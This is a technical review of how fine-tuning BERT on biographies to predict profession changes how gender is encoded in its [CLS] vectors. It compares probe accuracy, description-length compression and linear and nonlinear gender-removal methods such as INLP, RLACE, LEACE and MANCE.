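Fine-tuning BERT to predict profession makes profession much easier to read from the [CLS] vector and gender slightly harder. A linear probe still identifies gender in about 96% of biographies afterwards. How the vector encodes gender changes more than the probe's accuracy does, which matters for methods that remove gender using the average difference between the vectors for women's and men's biographies.

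### Accuracy on the whole vector

The fullest comparison is in an appendix by Naowarat and colleagues. They applied their four measures (retention, leakage, purity and interference) to pretrained BERT and to BERT fine-tuned on profession, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' 2022 experiments. The fine-tuned results are averages over five models trained with different random seeds. These models had already been trained on the biographies used to find the subspaces, which came from the training set, but not on those used to train the probes, which came from the development set.

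Profession accuracy on the whole vector rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and gender accuracy fell from 99.1% to 96.1%. The gender probe made about four times as many mistakes as before, but it kept 93% of its lead over the majority baseline of 53.5%. It is unsurprising that most of the lead remained, since the profession loss doesn't penalise the model for keeping gender information. The 96.1% may be slightly too low because the probe had to fit 768 weights on the relatively small development set. A single direction that logistic regression found in the training set gave 96.9%.

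### What random directions pick up

To measure how prominent a concept is, which a probe's accuracy on the whole vector doesn't show, Naowarat and colleagues used random subspaces. They drew as many random directions as the concept has labels (28 for profession and two for gender), projected the vectors onto them and trained the usual probes on the result. The table below gives all the results as accuracies, though the paper reports some as error rates.

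| Input to the probe | Concept | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Profession | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Whole vector | Gender | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| 28 random directions | Profession | 53.4% | 84.1% |
| 28 random directions | Gender | 95.4% | 81.8% |
| 2 random directions | Profession | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| 2 random directions | Gender | 60.3% | 55.3% |

After fine-tuning, 28 random directions predicted profession as accurately as all 768 numbers in the vector. Before fine-tuning, accuracy with 28 directions was only about halfway between the majority baseline and the accuracy with the whole vector. Gender, by contrast, became harder to predict from random directions. The paper cites the fall from 60.3% to 55.3% with two directions, but 60.3% was already close to the baseline. The fall from 95.4% to 81.8% with 28 directions is stronger evidence that gender has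 become less prominent.

A random direction can become better at identifying profession even if the profession signal stays the same, because other variation can shrink. Suppose dots on graph paper represent people in two professions, and the professions' averages are ten squares apart horizontally. Within each profession, the dots have a standard deviation of one square horizontally and ten squares vertically. Horizontal position identifies the profession almost perfectly. A direction at 60 degrees to the horizontal, chosen without looking at the labels, picks up mostly vertical scatter and identifies the profession only 61% of the time. If the vertical scatter shrinks to one square, the horizontal direction works as well as before, but the 60-degree direction is right 99% of the time because the profession signal is now a larger share of the variation between dots.

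The result for profession means that most of the variation between fine-tuned vectors is now variation between professions. Almost any direction in the space now carries some information about profession, but this doesn't mean that the model stores hundreds of separate copies of it. The differences between the average vectors for the 28 professions span at most 27 directions, and if those directions dominate, 28 random directions will almost certainly pick them all up.

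### The average difference between women and men

Naowarat and colleagues also estimated the gender subspace with LEACE and four other methods that use the labels. Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) takes the weights of a trained classifier. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction in which the gap between women and men is largest relative to the spread within each group. COV takes the covariance between the vector and the label. For gender, this is the difference between the two averages, the same direction that mean projection deletes. Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) uses the averages themselves. As the paper describes it, CPCA doesn't subtract the overall average first, so its gender subspace is a plane that contains the difference between the averages and one more direction.

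The choice of method made a large difference to how well a probe could detect gender inside the subspace in the fine-tuned models, but almost no difference in pretrained BERT.

| Method | Retention before | Retention after | Purity before | Purity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 99.3% | 96.9% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 95.9% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 95.9% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
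| COV | 99.1% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| CPCA | 99.2% | 73.6% | 68.3% | 48.7% |

After fine-tuning, retention fell by about 26 points for the two methods based on plain averages. Their purity also fell, so a probe can now predict profession from the supposed gender subspace. With COV, a probe given a single number per biography predicted profession from 28 options with 45.9% accuracy, compared with a majority baseline of 30.0%.

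LDA and LEACE have identical scores because, for two groups, the probe weights LEACE uses to measure gender in a vector are the same as LDA's up to scale. Unlike COV and CPCA, both methods give less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot for reasons other than gender.

The likely explanation is that the average difference between women and men now mostly reflects their different professions. Let a be the share of women who work in a given profession and b the share of men who do. Let m be the midpoint between the average vectors of the women and the men in that profession, and d the difference between those two averages. Then, summing over the 28 professions,

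μ₊ − μ₋ = Σ (a − b) m + Σ ½(a + b) d

The first sum arises because women and men have different jobs. It would exist even if female and male surgeons had identical vectors. The second sum comes from differences between women and men in the same profession. Fine-tuning pushes the professions apart, which makes the first sum larger, but nothing in the loss makes the second larger.

In a constructed example, 80% of women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. The first coordinate, the gender axis, is +2 for women and −2 for men. The second is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the women's and men's averages is (4, 1.2), which is 17 degrees from the gender axis, and a vector's position along this direction predicts gender with 98% accuracy. If fine-tuning moves the nurses to +10 and the surgeons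 to −10 without changing the gender coordinate, the difference becomes (4, 12), which is 72 degrees from the gender axis. Splitting the vectors at the midpoint along this new direction separates nurses from surgeons, so it predicts gender with only 80% accuracy. LDA's direction moves from 10 degrees to 3 degrees from the gender axis and still predicts gender with 98% accuracy.

BERT's scores follow the same pattern, but this is an inference because Naowarat and colleagues don't split the average difference into its two parts. They also don't report how well profession alone predicts gender, which would show how much of COV's 72.9% comes from profession. They take the lower gender purity as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses gender. But purity stayed at about 70% for MLR, LDA and LEACE, so fine-tuning changed how much profession the average-based methods mix into their estimate of gender.

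A mismatch between training and test biographies can't be the main cause of the lower retention, because LDA used the same training biographies and its direction still worked on the test set. A mismatch could still contribute, since the subspaces come from biographies that the model was fine-tuned on.

### Gender inside the profession subspace

With profession as the main concept, purity is the error rate of a gender probe inside the profession subspace. According to the paper's text, purity rose after fine-tuning for every method, but the paper's figures show a small fall for MLR, from 13.5% to 12.9%. Purity did rise for the other four methods, from 26.6% to 36.9% for LDA and LEACE and from 0.8% to about 11% for COV and CPCA. It also rose for random subspaces, from 4.6% to 18.2%.

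Some of the increase was expected because the gender probe's error on the whole vector also rose, from 0.9% to 3.9%. On a scale where 0 is the error on the whole vector and 100 is the error from always guessing the majority class, LDA's purity rose from 56 to 77 and MLR's fell from 28 to 21. The paper doesn't report the spread across the five models, so MLR's fall may be noise, but there is no sign of a rise.

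MLR is the exception that matters most to someone who uses a profession classifier. Its subspace is the span of the classifier's weights, so a linear probe in that subspace has the same information as one that sees the classifier's 28 scores. An error of 12.9% means that gender is predictable from those scores with 87% accuracy. Before fine-tuning the figure was 86.5%. Fine-tuning therefore made the scores better at predicting profession without making them noticeably less informative about gender. (The classifier in question is a new logistic regression trained on the [CLS] vectors, but the fine-tuned model's own last layer has the same form.)

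LDA's profession subspace contains less gender information. Gender accuracy inside it fell from 73.4% to 63.1%, while profession accuracy rose from 76.0% to 84.4%. A classifier can therefore predict profession about as well from directions that contain much less gender information, but ordinary logistic regression isn't trained to find them.

### Probing by description length

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured the same change with a different kind of probe and describe a dramatic fall in gender information. They used the method from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help, rather than how accurate the probe is after training.

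Imagine a sender who has the vector and the gender label of every biography, and a receiver who has only the vectors. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. If both sides have the same probe and it gives the true label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits if the probe gave the true label a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave it 0.1. The receiver doesn't have a trained probe to begin with, so the two sides build one as they go along:

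1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at one bit each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block.
3. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender encodes another block.
4. They continue until the receiver has every label.

The total number of bits is the online code length. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the online code length, so a high value means the concept is easy to extract.

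Suppose there are 1,000 biographies, and the sender and receiver retrain the probe after 100, 200 and 400 labels. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each. Gender is easy to predict from one model's vectors, and the three probes need 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 bits per label. The total is 100 + 20 + 20 + 30 = 170 bits, and the compression is 1,000 / 170, or about 5.9. With another model's vectors, the probes learn more slowly and need 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label, so the total is 400 bits and the compression is 2.5. A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might still reach the same accuracy on both models, but the compression differs because the online code also counts how many labels the probe needs to reach that accuracy.

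Voita and Titov show why it can be useful to measure the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, as well as a probe's accuracy. In one of their tests, probes predicted arbitrary tags assigned to words more accurately than real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. But the arbitrary tags took about 75% more bits to transmit, because the probe had to memorise them word by word. Accuracy alone would have made it seem that the vectors encode the arbitrary tags better.

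Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the ratio inverted, as the online code length divided by the code length without a probe. This must be a slip, because they report a compression of 23.47 for gender in the last layer of pretrained BERT and treat higher values as more gender information. With the ratio as printed, the probe would have needed about 23 bits to send a label that takes one bit without it. Voita and Titov's results confirm that the online code length should be the divisor. In one task, they transmitted 207,830 yes-or-no labels in about 51,000 bits and reported a compression of 4.0. A compression of 23.47 therefore means that sending gender took an average of 0.043 bits per biography.

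### Gender information layer by layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned the base-sized and large versions of BERT, along with RoBERTa, a similarly designed model pretrained on more text, to predict which of the 28 professions each biography described. Each model made five passes through the data. They then ran the description-length probe for gender on every layer and compared each result with the same layer of the pretrained model and with a control, a model of the same design that started from random weights and received the same profession training.

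Gender compression fell substantially in all three models, most of all in the last layers, where the pretrained models had encoded gender most strongly. In many cases the fine-tuned model had lower compression than its randomised control. The controls, which had also been trained on professions, had lower compression than untrained models. This suggests that profession training itself makes gender harder to extract, whether or not the model had learned about gender in pretraining. The paper presents these results as a graph and gives no numbers for the fine-tuned models.

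Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) had already found the same thing in RoBERTa in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. With a linear probe on the [CLS] vector, gender compression fell from 10.12 before fine-tuning to 4.12 after ten passes through the biographies, averaged over ten random seeds. An untrained RoBERTa scored 5.61. They probed a test set cut down to equal numbers of women and men in each profession. The probe therefore couldn't infer gender from profession, so the fall can't be a side effect of changes in how well the vectors encode profession.

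A score below that of an untrained network doesn't mean that gender is hidden, because even an untrained network encodes some of it. The biographies contain names and pronouns, and random weights pass some trace of "she" or "he" from one token's vector to another's. A compression of 5.61 is roughly what one would expect from a probe with 97% accuracy. The untrained network is still a useful control for judging what a model has learned to emphasise.

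Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning may actively suppress gender in favour of features that help with the task, but the results can be explained without active suppression. Once profession accounts for most of the variation between vectors, gender lies in directions where the vectors differ relatively little. A probe that learns by small adjustments to its weights takes longer to pick up such directions, which makes the online code longer. They also suggest that the bias of a fine-tuned model may come largely from its classification layer, which would need to be tested on the model's decisions.

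Whether compression rises or falls after fine-tuning, and by how much, depends on the training data and the task. When Orgad and colleagues balanced the training set by repeating biographies until each profession had as many women as men, compression after fine-tuning was 8.52, about twice as high as with the original data. When they balanced it by dropping biographies instead, compression was 3.57. They don't explain the difference, and results varied a lot between random seeds.

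They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. After masking the pronouns, they probed the vectors of profession words for the gender stereotypically associated with each profession. Fine-tuning raised compression from 0.96 to 1.98. (A value below 1 means the probe made so many mistakes that the code was longer with it than without it.) A link between professions and pronouns helps with coreference, at least on typical text, so it makes sense that training strengthened it.

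### Why a large fall in compression fits a small fall in accuracy

An accuracy of 96.1% and a dramatic loss of gender information look like conflicting results, but near the top of the scale they amount to much the same thing. Suppose a probe is right 99.1% of the time and always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.991. Its average cost is

−0.991 log₂ 0.991 − 0.009 log₂ 0.009 = 0.074 bits per label

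which is a compression of 13.5. A probe that is right 96.1% of the time, with a matching probability of 0.961, costs 0.238 bits, a compression of 4.2. A fall of three percentage points in accuracy thus cuts compression by more than two thirds, before counting any extra labels that the probe needs for training.

Orgad and colleagues encoded the first 2% of the labels at one bit each. Including this in the calculation gives compression scores of 10.8 before fine-tuning and 4.0 after, close to the 10.12 and 4.12 they measured. The match is partly luck, since the accuracies are for BERT on the full test set and the measured compression scores are for RoBERTa on a balanced one. Even so, the calculation shows that studies of accuracy and studies of compression can describe the same change. Accuracy is still 96% after fine-tuning, but compression falls by more than half because the number of errors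 has quadrupled.

Accuracy is the more useful measure if the worry is that someone with plenty of labelled biographies could recover gender from the vectors, and fine-tuning offers almost no protection against that. Compression better indicates how readily a new classifier trained on little data would pick up gender.

### The 85.42% figure

Ravfogel and colleagues report a gender accuracy of 85.42% for their fine-tuned BERT, compared with 99.84% for the frozen model. If the lower figure were right, fine-tuning would have removed almost a third of the probe's lead over the majority baseline. Naowarat and colleagues, who used the same procedure, report a loss of about 7% of that lead.

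Another number in the same set of results casts doubt on the 85.42%. After one step of INLP, which deletes a single direction that predicts gender, the accuracy of a new gender probe was 96.30%. A projection cannot add information. Any linear score that a probe computes from the projected vector Px is also a linear score of the original vector:

w·(Px) = (Pᵀw)·x

A probe on the original vectors could have made the same predictions and reached the same 96.30%. Removing directions sometimes helps a probe generalise, because it has fewer directions to overfit, but removing one out of 768 can't account for a difference of 11 percentage points.

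The most plausible explanation is that the probe behind the 85.42% wasn't fully trained. The figure hardly varied across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which points to a systematic cause such as too few training steps or too strong a penalty on large weights. Either would lower accuracy more on fine-tuned vectors, because gender lies there in directions with little variation, which a probe needs large weights to use. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers fitted this probe, so the cause remains a guess. Naowarat and colleagues' 96.1% is the better estimate, and the 96.30% is consistent with it.

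The discrepancy affects how one judges removal methods. INLP's first step seems to have made gender easier to predict if the baseline is 85.42%, but it had almost no effect if the baseline is 96%.

### Clusters and dominant directions

Studies of other tasks suggest why fine-tuning has these effects. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines five versions of BERT, from tiny to base size, on five language tasks. It uses a method that sorts vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each containing only one label. If every label forms a single cluster, a linear classifier can separate all the labels.

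One of the five tasks was to sort questions into 50 types using the [CLS] vector, which makes it the most similar to profession prediction. In the last layer of base-sized BERT, the questions formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, because fine-tuning gathered questions of the same type together. On the other four tasks, each label already formed one cluster, and fine-tuning pushed the clusters further apart. Every label ended up farther from its nearest neighbour. The clusters moved by different amounts and in different directions, so the change wasn't uniform scaling, but they largely kept their relative positions.

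If the same happens with biographies, the vectors for female and male surgeons would move closer together because they share a label, while surgeons as a whole would move away from nurses. Both movements would make profession dominate the differences between vectors, and would explain why the average difference between women and men comes to reflect the jobs they do. This extrapolates from Zhou and Srikumar's results, because none of their five tasks involved gender.

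If this process went to its limit, all biographies of surgeons would have the same vector. Image classifiers approach that state, called neural collapse, when training continues long after they have learned every training example. The vectors of a fully collapsed BERT would contain no information about gender beyond what the profession implies. The fine-tuned models are far from collapse, since gender can still be predicted from their vectors with 96% accuracy on the test biographies.

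In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) studied which directions carry the information a task needs. They fine-tuned BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, representing each sentence by the average of its token vectors, and ranked the 768 directions by how much the vectors vary along them. Before fine-tuning, deleting the 12 most dominant directions raised the score on this task from 54.1 to 69.2, so those directions had mostly interfered with the task. After fine-tuning, the same deletion lowered the score from 84.4 to 82.1, while deleting the 700 least dominant directions lowered it only to 82.9. Fine-tuning had moved much of the task's information into the directions with the most variation.

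This fits the random-subspace results, since random directions mainly pick up whatever varies most. More generally, the paper tested whether fine-tuning spreads the vectors more evenly over all directions, a property called isotropy. Fine-tuning made the spread slightly more even, especially in the upper layers, but it remained very uneven, and in most layers the [CLS] vectors were less evenly spread than the rest. An even spread therefore doesn't explain why 28 random directions suffice for profession.

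Fine-tuning also changes the upper layers most. Zhou and Srikumar found this when they compared the layers of base-sized BERT, and in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's experiments, gender compression fell most in the same layers. Removal methods usually work on the last layer's [CLS] vector, which is therefore one of the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes most.

Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning made the distances between label clusters in the training set match those in the test set less closely. For part-of-speech tagging with a small BERT, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72, and for one task involving prepositions it fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This usually did little harm to task accuracy. But a projection used to remove information may be less suited to new biographies if it is fitted to a fine-tuned model's representations of the training biographies rather than a pretrained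 model's.

### The missing angle

None of these measurements directly shows how far fine-tuning turns the gender direction. Naowarat and colleagues, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, Orgad and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues do not report the angle between the directions before and after fine-tuning, which would help to predict whether a projection fitted to the pretrained model still works afterward. The nearest measurement is in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020), which compares the main gender direction at BERT's input with the one at each of its twelve layers. The directions were similar, but they all belong to one model, so the comparison does not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

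These researchers could easily compute the angle from vectors they already had, but one angle wouldn't be enough. In the constructed example with nurses and surgeons, the difference between the women's and men's averages turned by 55 degrees, while LDA's direction turned by only about 8. Someone who tracked only LDA's direction would conclude that the encoding of gender had hardly changed, even though a mean projection fitted before fine-tuning would now miss most of the difference between the averages.

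## Removing gender from a model that is already fine-tuned

Gender is easiest to remove after fine-tuning, because only the last layer needs refitting. In a 2022 experiment, deleting a single direction from the fine-tuned vectors reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to chance. In a 2026 study, a stricter test still predicted gender correctly for about 68% of biographies after a similar removal. Profession accuracy fell by at most two points in both studies.

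### One direction or a hundred

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from both the frozen and the fine-tuned model with two methods, RLACE and INLP. RLACE searches for the projection that most hinders a gender classifier, while INLP repeatedly deletes the direction a gender probe uses. The majority baseline for the gender scores below is 53.52%.

| Directions removed | Gender, frozen | Profession, frozen | Gender, fine-tuned | Profession, fine-tuned |
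|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.84% | 79.91% | 85.42% | 84.71% |
| 1, by RLACE | 52.16% | 79.21% | 53.61% | 83.42% |
| 50 (frozen) or 100 (fine-tuned), by RLACE | 53.24% | 76.73% | 53.87% | 80.93% |
| 1, by INLP | 99.30% | 79.58% | 96.30% | 85.41% |
| 50 (frozen) or 100 (fine-tuned), by INLP | 51.95% | 71.27% | 62.76% | 83.74% |

Removing one direction with RLACE was enough to hide gender in both models. In the fine-tuned model, it reduced gender accuracy to 53.61% and profession accuracy from 84.71% to 83.42%. Removing 100 directions hid gender no better and lowered profession accuracy by almost four points.

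INLP was less effective at removing gender from the fine-tuned model. Fifty steps had been enough to hide gender in the frozen vectors, but after 100 steps on the fine-tuned ones, a probe still predicted gender with 62.76% accuracy, while profession accuracy fell by only one point.

A likely reason is that INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights, but removing gender requires deleting the difference between the women's and men's averages. Fine-tuning moves these two directions apart. In the constructed example with nurses and surgeons, which uses LDA's weights in place of the probe's, the angle between them is 6 degrees before fine-tuning and 69 degrees afterwards. One INLP step therefore removes 89% of the difference between the averages before fine-tuning, but only 7% afterwards.

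Real BERT fits this only partly, since one step barely affected the frozen model either, but the rest of the pattern matches. After fine-tuning, the average difference between women and men mostly reflects their professions. INLP left the profession information almost intact, so a probe that can tell nurses from surgeons can use that to guess gender.

Both baselines for the fine-tuned model are probably too low. For gender, about 96% is a better estimate than 85.42%. For profession, a classifier scored 85.41% after one INLP step, so a classifier refitted on the whole vector should do about as well. The 84.71% profession baseline may come from the fine-tuned model's own last layer, without refitting. With a baseline of 85.4%, removing the single RLACE direction lowered profession accuracy by two points, not 1.3.

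### A probe trained on new biographies

Naowarat and colleagues ran their removal tests on pretrained BERT and five fine-tuned models, using the same five methods as for retention. The table shows what new probes could still predict after each method had removed gender.

| Method used to remove gender | Gender, pretrained | Gender, fine-tuned | Profession, pretrained | Profession, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
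| None | 99.1% | 96.1% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| MLR | 98.7% | 92.7% | 74.5% | 84.1% |
| LDA | 99.0% | 94.1% | 74.7% | 84.2% |
| CPCA | 58.2% | 66.6% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| COV | 58.6% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| LEACE | 58.6% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 84.1% |

After LEACE, the accuracy of gender probes rose from 58.6% to 68.5% with fine-tuning. If 0% is the majority baseline and 100% is the accuracy on the whole vector, this is a rise from 11% to 35%. Accuracy was about the same after COV and CPCA, the other two methods based on averages. COV and LEACE delete the same direction for gender, so the 0.7-point difference must come from how the probes were trained. MLR and LDA, which delete the directions given by a classifier's weights, left gender accuracy above 92%.

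Profession also became harder to remove after fine-tuning. LEACE reduced profession accuracy to the 30.0% baseline in the pretrained model but only to 38.0% in the fine-tuned ones. MLR deletes the weight directions of a profession classifier. This lowered profession accuracy from 74.7% to 63.8% in the pretrained model, but a new classifier trained on the fine-tuned vectors still scored 84.1%, the same as without removal.

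Removing gender with LEACE lowered profession accuracy by 1.2 points before fine-tuning but did not lower it afterwards. This is surprising because the direction LEACE deletes from the fine-tuned vectors largely encodes profession. The 28 professions may be so well separated that they can be told apart without that direction. Similarly, three clusters of dots at the corners of a triangle usually remain distinct when all the dots are projected onto a single line.

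The result also suggests that gender can be removed without losing the two points lost with RLACE. That loss may come from the particular direction RLACE found. Removing profession reduced gender accuracy more than removing gender reduced profession accuracy. In the fine-tuned models, it lowered gender accuracy from 96.1% to 86.2%, probably because it deletes up to 27 directions instead of one.

### Why RLACE could reach chance

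The conflict between 53.6% and 68.5% may be due to which biographies were used to train the final gender probe. Naowarat and colleagues trained theirs on biographies that they hadn't used to fit the projection. They cite the RLACE paper as an example of earlier work that used the same data for both. That paper's appendix gives the sizes of the three sets and states that the development set was used to choose settings, but it doesn't state which set was used to train the final probe.

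If the projection was fitted on the probe's training set, a score close to 53.5% was almost guaranteed. After the projection, a logistic regression trained on those biographies ignores the vectors and always predicts the majority gender. It does the same on a separate test set, even if the test vectors still encode gender. A probe trained on new biographies can pick up any gap between the genders that the projection missed.

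The comparison between RLACE and INLP has the same weakness. On the data used to fit each method, RLACE nearly equalises the averages, while INLP leaves a gap between them that a probe can learn. The scores of 53.61% and 62.76% therefore don't show which method would hide gender better from a probe trained on other biographies.

### How much sampling error can explain

This explains the first study's low score but not the second study's high one. Naowarat and colleagues describe the leakage as a failure to generalise and suggest that fine-tuning may increase redundancy, but they don't test what causes it in the fine-tuned models. The explanations below are inferred from rough calculations using their published figures and are untested.

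The obvious suspect is sampling error in the averages of women and men. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. With n biographies split equally between women and men, each group's average has a sampling variance of 2/n per coordinate, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n. Over d coordinates, the gap that remains after the projection is about

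√(4d/n) = √(4 × 768 / 255,710) = 0.11

standard deviations. Even a classifier that knew the exact direction of this gap would be right only 52% of the time with balanced groups. With the real majority of 53.5%, it would score about 53.8%.

A result of 68.5% would require a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations, nearly nine times as large. Sampling error would produce a gap of that size only if the training set had about 3,400 biographies instead of 255,710. Sampling error can't explain the leakage from pretrained BERT either, since 58.6% corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations.

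Leakage can also be expressed as an angle. Suppose the difference between the averages for women and men has length D on new biographies and lies at an angle θ to the same difference in the training set. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, retention depends on D cos θ and leakage on D sin θ. For LEACE on the fine-tuned models, the retention of 95.9% gives D cos θ ≈ 3.5 and the leakage gives D sin θ ≈ 0.95, so θ is about 15 degrees. For pretrained BERT it is about 5 degrees. Sampling error accounts for less than 2 degrees in both cases.

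A turn of 15 degrees would lower retention by only about half a percentage point, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. The sine, which determines how much gender information remains after the direction is deleted, grows much faster. A direction can therefore identify gender almost as well as the whole vector does, even if deleting it leaves a lot of gender information behind.

### Other possible causes

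One possible explanation is that BERT had been trained on the same biographies as the projection. Fine-tuning pulls each training biography toward others with the same profession label, even if its text fits the label poorly. It can't use labels to move new biographies in this way, so the professions probably sit in slightly different places for them. Zhou and Srikumar found on other tasks that fine-tuning makes the distances between groups in the training set match those in the test set less closely. Because the average difference between women and men now mostly reflects their professions, a shift in the professions would also change the direction of that difference.

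This would explain why the angle grew with fine-tuning, but not the 5 degrees in pretrained BERT, which had never been trained on the profession labels.

The other possible explanation is that accuracy overstates the gap. The calculation above assumes bell-shaped distributions, but each gender is a mixture of professions. In the nurse and surgeon example after fine-tuning, mean projection puts everyone on a single line, with female nurses around −1.3, male surgeons around 1.3, female surgeons around 5.1 and male nurses around −5.1. The averages for women and men are both zero, so no linear score lowers the loss. Yet a rule that labels everyone below zero as a woman is right 72% of the time, because 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons.

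A logistic regression trained on the fitting data wouldn't adopt this rule, as it gains nothing by doing so. On new biographies, however, the averages are never exactly equal. If the women's average is even slightly lower, the regression gives the line a small weight, and accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off a person falls. (If the women's average is slightly higher, the regression adopts the opposite rule and does worse than chance.)

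Unequal covariances can have a similar effect. If women and men have the same average score but the men's scores are three times as spread out, a well-placed cut-off predicts gender correctly 62% of the time.

Two simple checks would help to separate these explanations. The first is to report the probe's loss as well as its accuracy. If the loss is no better than that of a constant guess, the averages have barely moved and the shape of the distributions is responsible. The second is to fit the projection on biographies that were not used in fine-tuning. With the 39,369 biographies of the development set, sampling error would leave a gap of about 0.28, which is enough for 56% accuracy with balanced groups. If leakage measured on a third set fell to around that level, the overlap between the two training sets would be the likely cause.

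### A parallel in speech

The same study found a larger failure in HuBERT, a model that turns each short stretch of a recording into a vector. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on the voices of 40 people to remove the speaker's identity, then trained and tested a probe on 40 other people. The probe still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% before the removal and 2.7% for always guessing the most common speaker.

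When they fitted LEACE on the same recordings they used to train the probe, leakage dropped to 2.7%, exactly the baseline. The removal therefore looked perfect or poor depending on whether LEACE and the probe were fitted on the same recordings. (One of the paper's tables prints the scores for these two set-ups in the wrong columns, but the text and another table make clear which is which.)

The vectors used for fitting came from only 40 people. Five hours of speech yield hundreds of thousands of vectors, so a calculation based on that number would wrongly predict very little leakage. With 1,172 people, leakage fell to 39.7% when LEACE deleted the same number of directions. Deleting 500 directions reduced it to 6.9% but raised the error rate for recognising speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%.

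The parallel with gender is loose, because each new speaker is a new label, while every set of biographies has the same two groups, women and men. In both cases, though, even a large number of vectors can give a poor estimate if they all share something that new vectors lack. For the fine-tuned models, the shared feature could be that BERT was trained on the texts those vectors represent.

### When gender and profession are strongly correlated

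Removing gender reduced accuracy only slightly on the full set of professions. Holstege and colleagues tested a harder case on fine-tuned BERT, using a single profession label that was closely tied to gender. They compared LEACE and mean projection with SPLINCE, which removes the covariance with gender while preserving the covariance with profession.

The task was to tell professors from everyone else. Half of the 75,000 training biographies were of professors, and the researchers varied how many of the professors were men. At the weakest correlation between gender and profession, half of the men and half of the women were professors. At the strongest, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were, which left only 3,750 female professors. The test set never had this correlation, so a classifier that used gender as a shortcut would lose accuracy there.

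For each level of correlation, they fine-tuned BERT, applied the projection to the [CLS] vectors and refitted the last layer with a penalty on large weights. They chose the strength of the penalty using validation data and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. They measured overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among female professors, male professors, women in other jobs and men in other jobs.

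SPLINCE had the highest overall and worst-group accuracy when the correlation was strong, and its lead grew as the correlation increased. The paper plots these accuracies without giving the numbers. At the strongest correlation, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the profession covariance, and mean projection left 0.1%. Mean projection removes the direction of the gender covariance orthogonally, so the share it leaves is the squared sine of the angle between the gender and profession covariances. That angle was therefore less than 2 degrees.

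SPLINCE outperformed the other methods because of the penalty on large weights, not because it kept information that they destroyed. When Holstege and colleagues fixed the penalty at a very low value, the differences between the methods disappeared, as their theory predicts.

The choice of method mattered much less on the full dataset with all 28 professions. Without refitting the last layer, mean projection lowered profession accuracy from 81.3% to 78.4%, while LEACE and SPLINCE both lowered it only to 81.1%. After refitting, accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% with all three methods, the same as without any removal. Someone who can refit the last layer on the real mix of professions may as well use the simplest method.

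These models were also less thoroughly fine-tuned than those of Ravfogel and colleagues, which reached 84.7%. The learning rate was fifty times lower, and the paper doesn't mention momentum, which the earlier study used to speed up training. In the professor experiment with no correlation, the last layer's covariance with gender was still more than twice as long as its covariance with profession (1.37 against 0.57). The results may not carry over to a model in which profession dominates the vectors.

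### Gender that only a neural network can find

All the removal results so far concern linear probes, but a small neural network can often still recover gender from the same vectors. This matters most if other people have access to the vectors.

The nurse and surgeon example shows how a network could still identify gender after mean projection. Male nurses, female nurses, male surgeons and female surgeons lie along the line in that order. A network can divide the line into four stretches and be right about 90% of the time, even though the averages for women and men are equal. In effect, it identifies the profession first and then uses the remaining difference between women and men in that profession.

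*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested how well a network could predict gender from real biographies after LEACE. It used vectors from the middle layer of 13 text-generating language models, not BERT, and doesn't mention fine-tuning them on professions. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units still predicted gender with an average accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy for individual models ranged from 53.9% to 88.9%.

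Their own method, MANCE, edits each vector in small steps:

1. It trains a network to predict gender and finds the change to the vector that would most affect the prediction.
2. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary, so that the result still looks like a natural vector.
3. It moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
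4. It repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight rounds.

The strongest version first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which women's and men's vectors differ most in spread. When each model could lose up to five points of profession accuracy, this method brought average gender accuracy down to 53.9%, exactly the baseline, and lowered profession accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. It reached chance on 12 of the 13 models under that limit, but on only three when the limit was one point.

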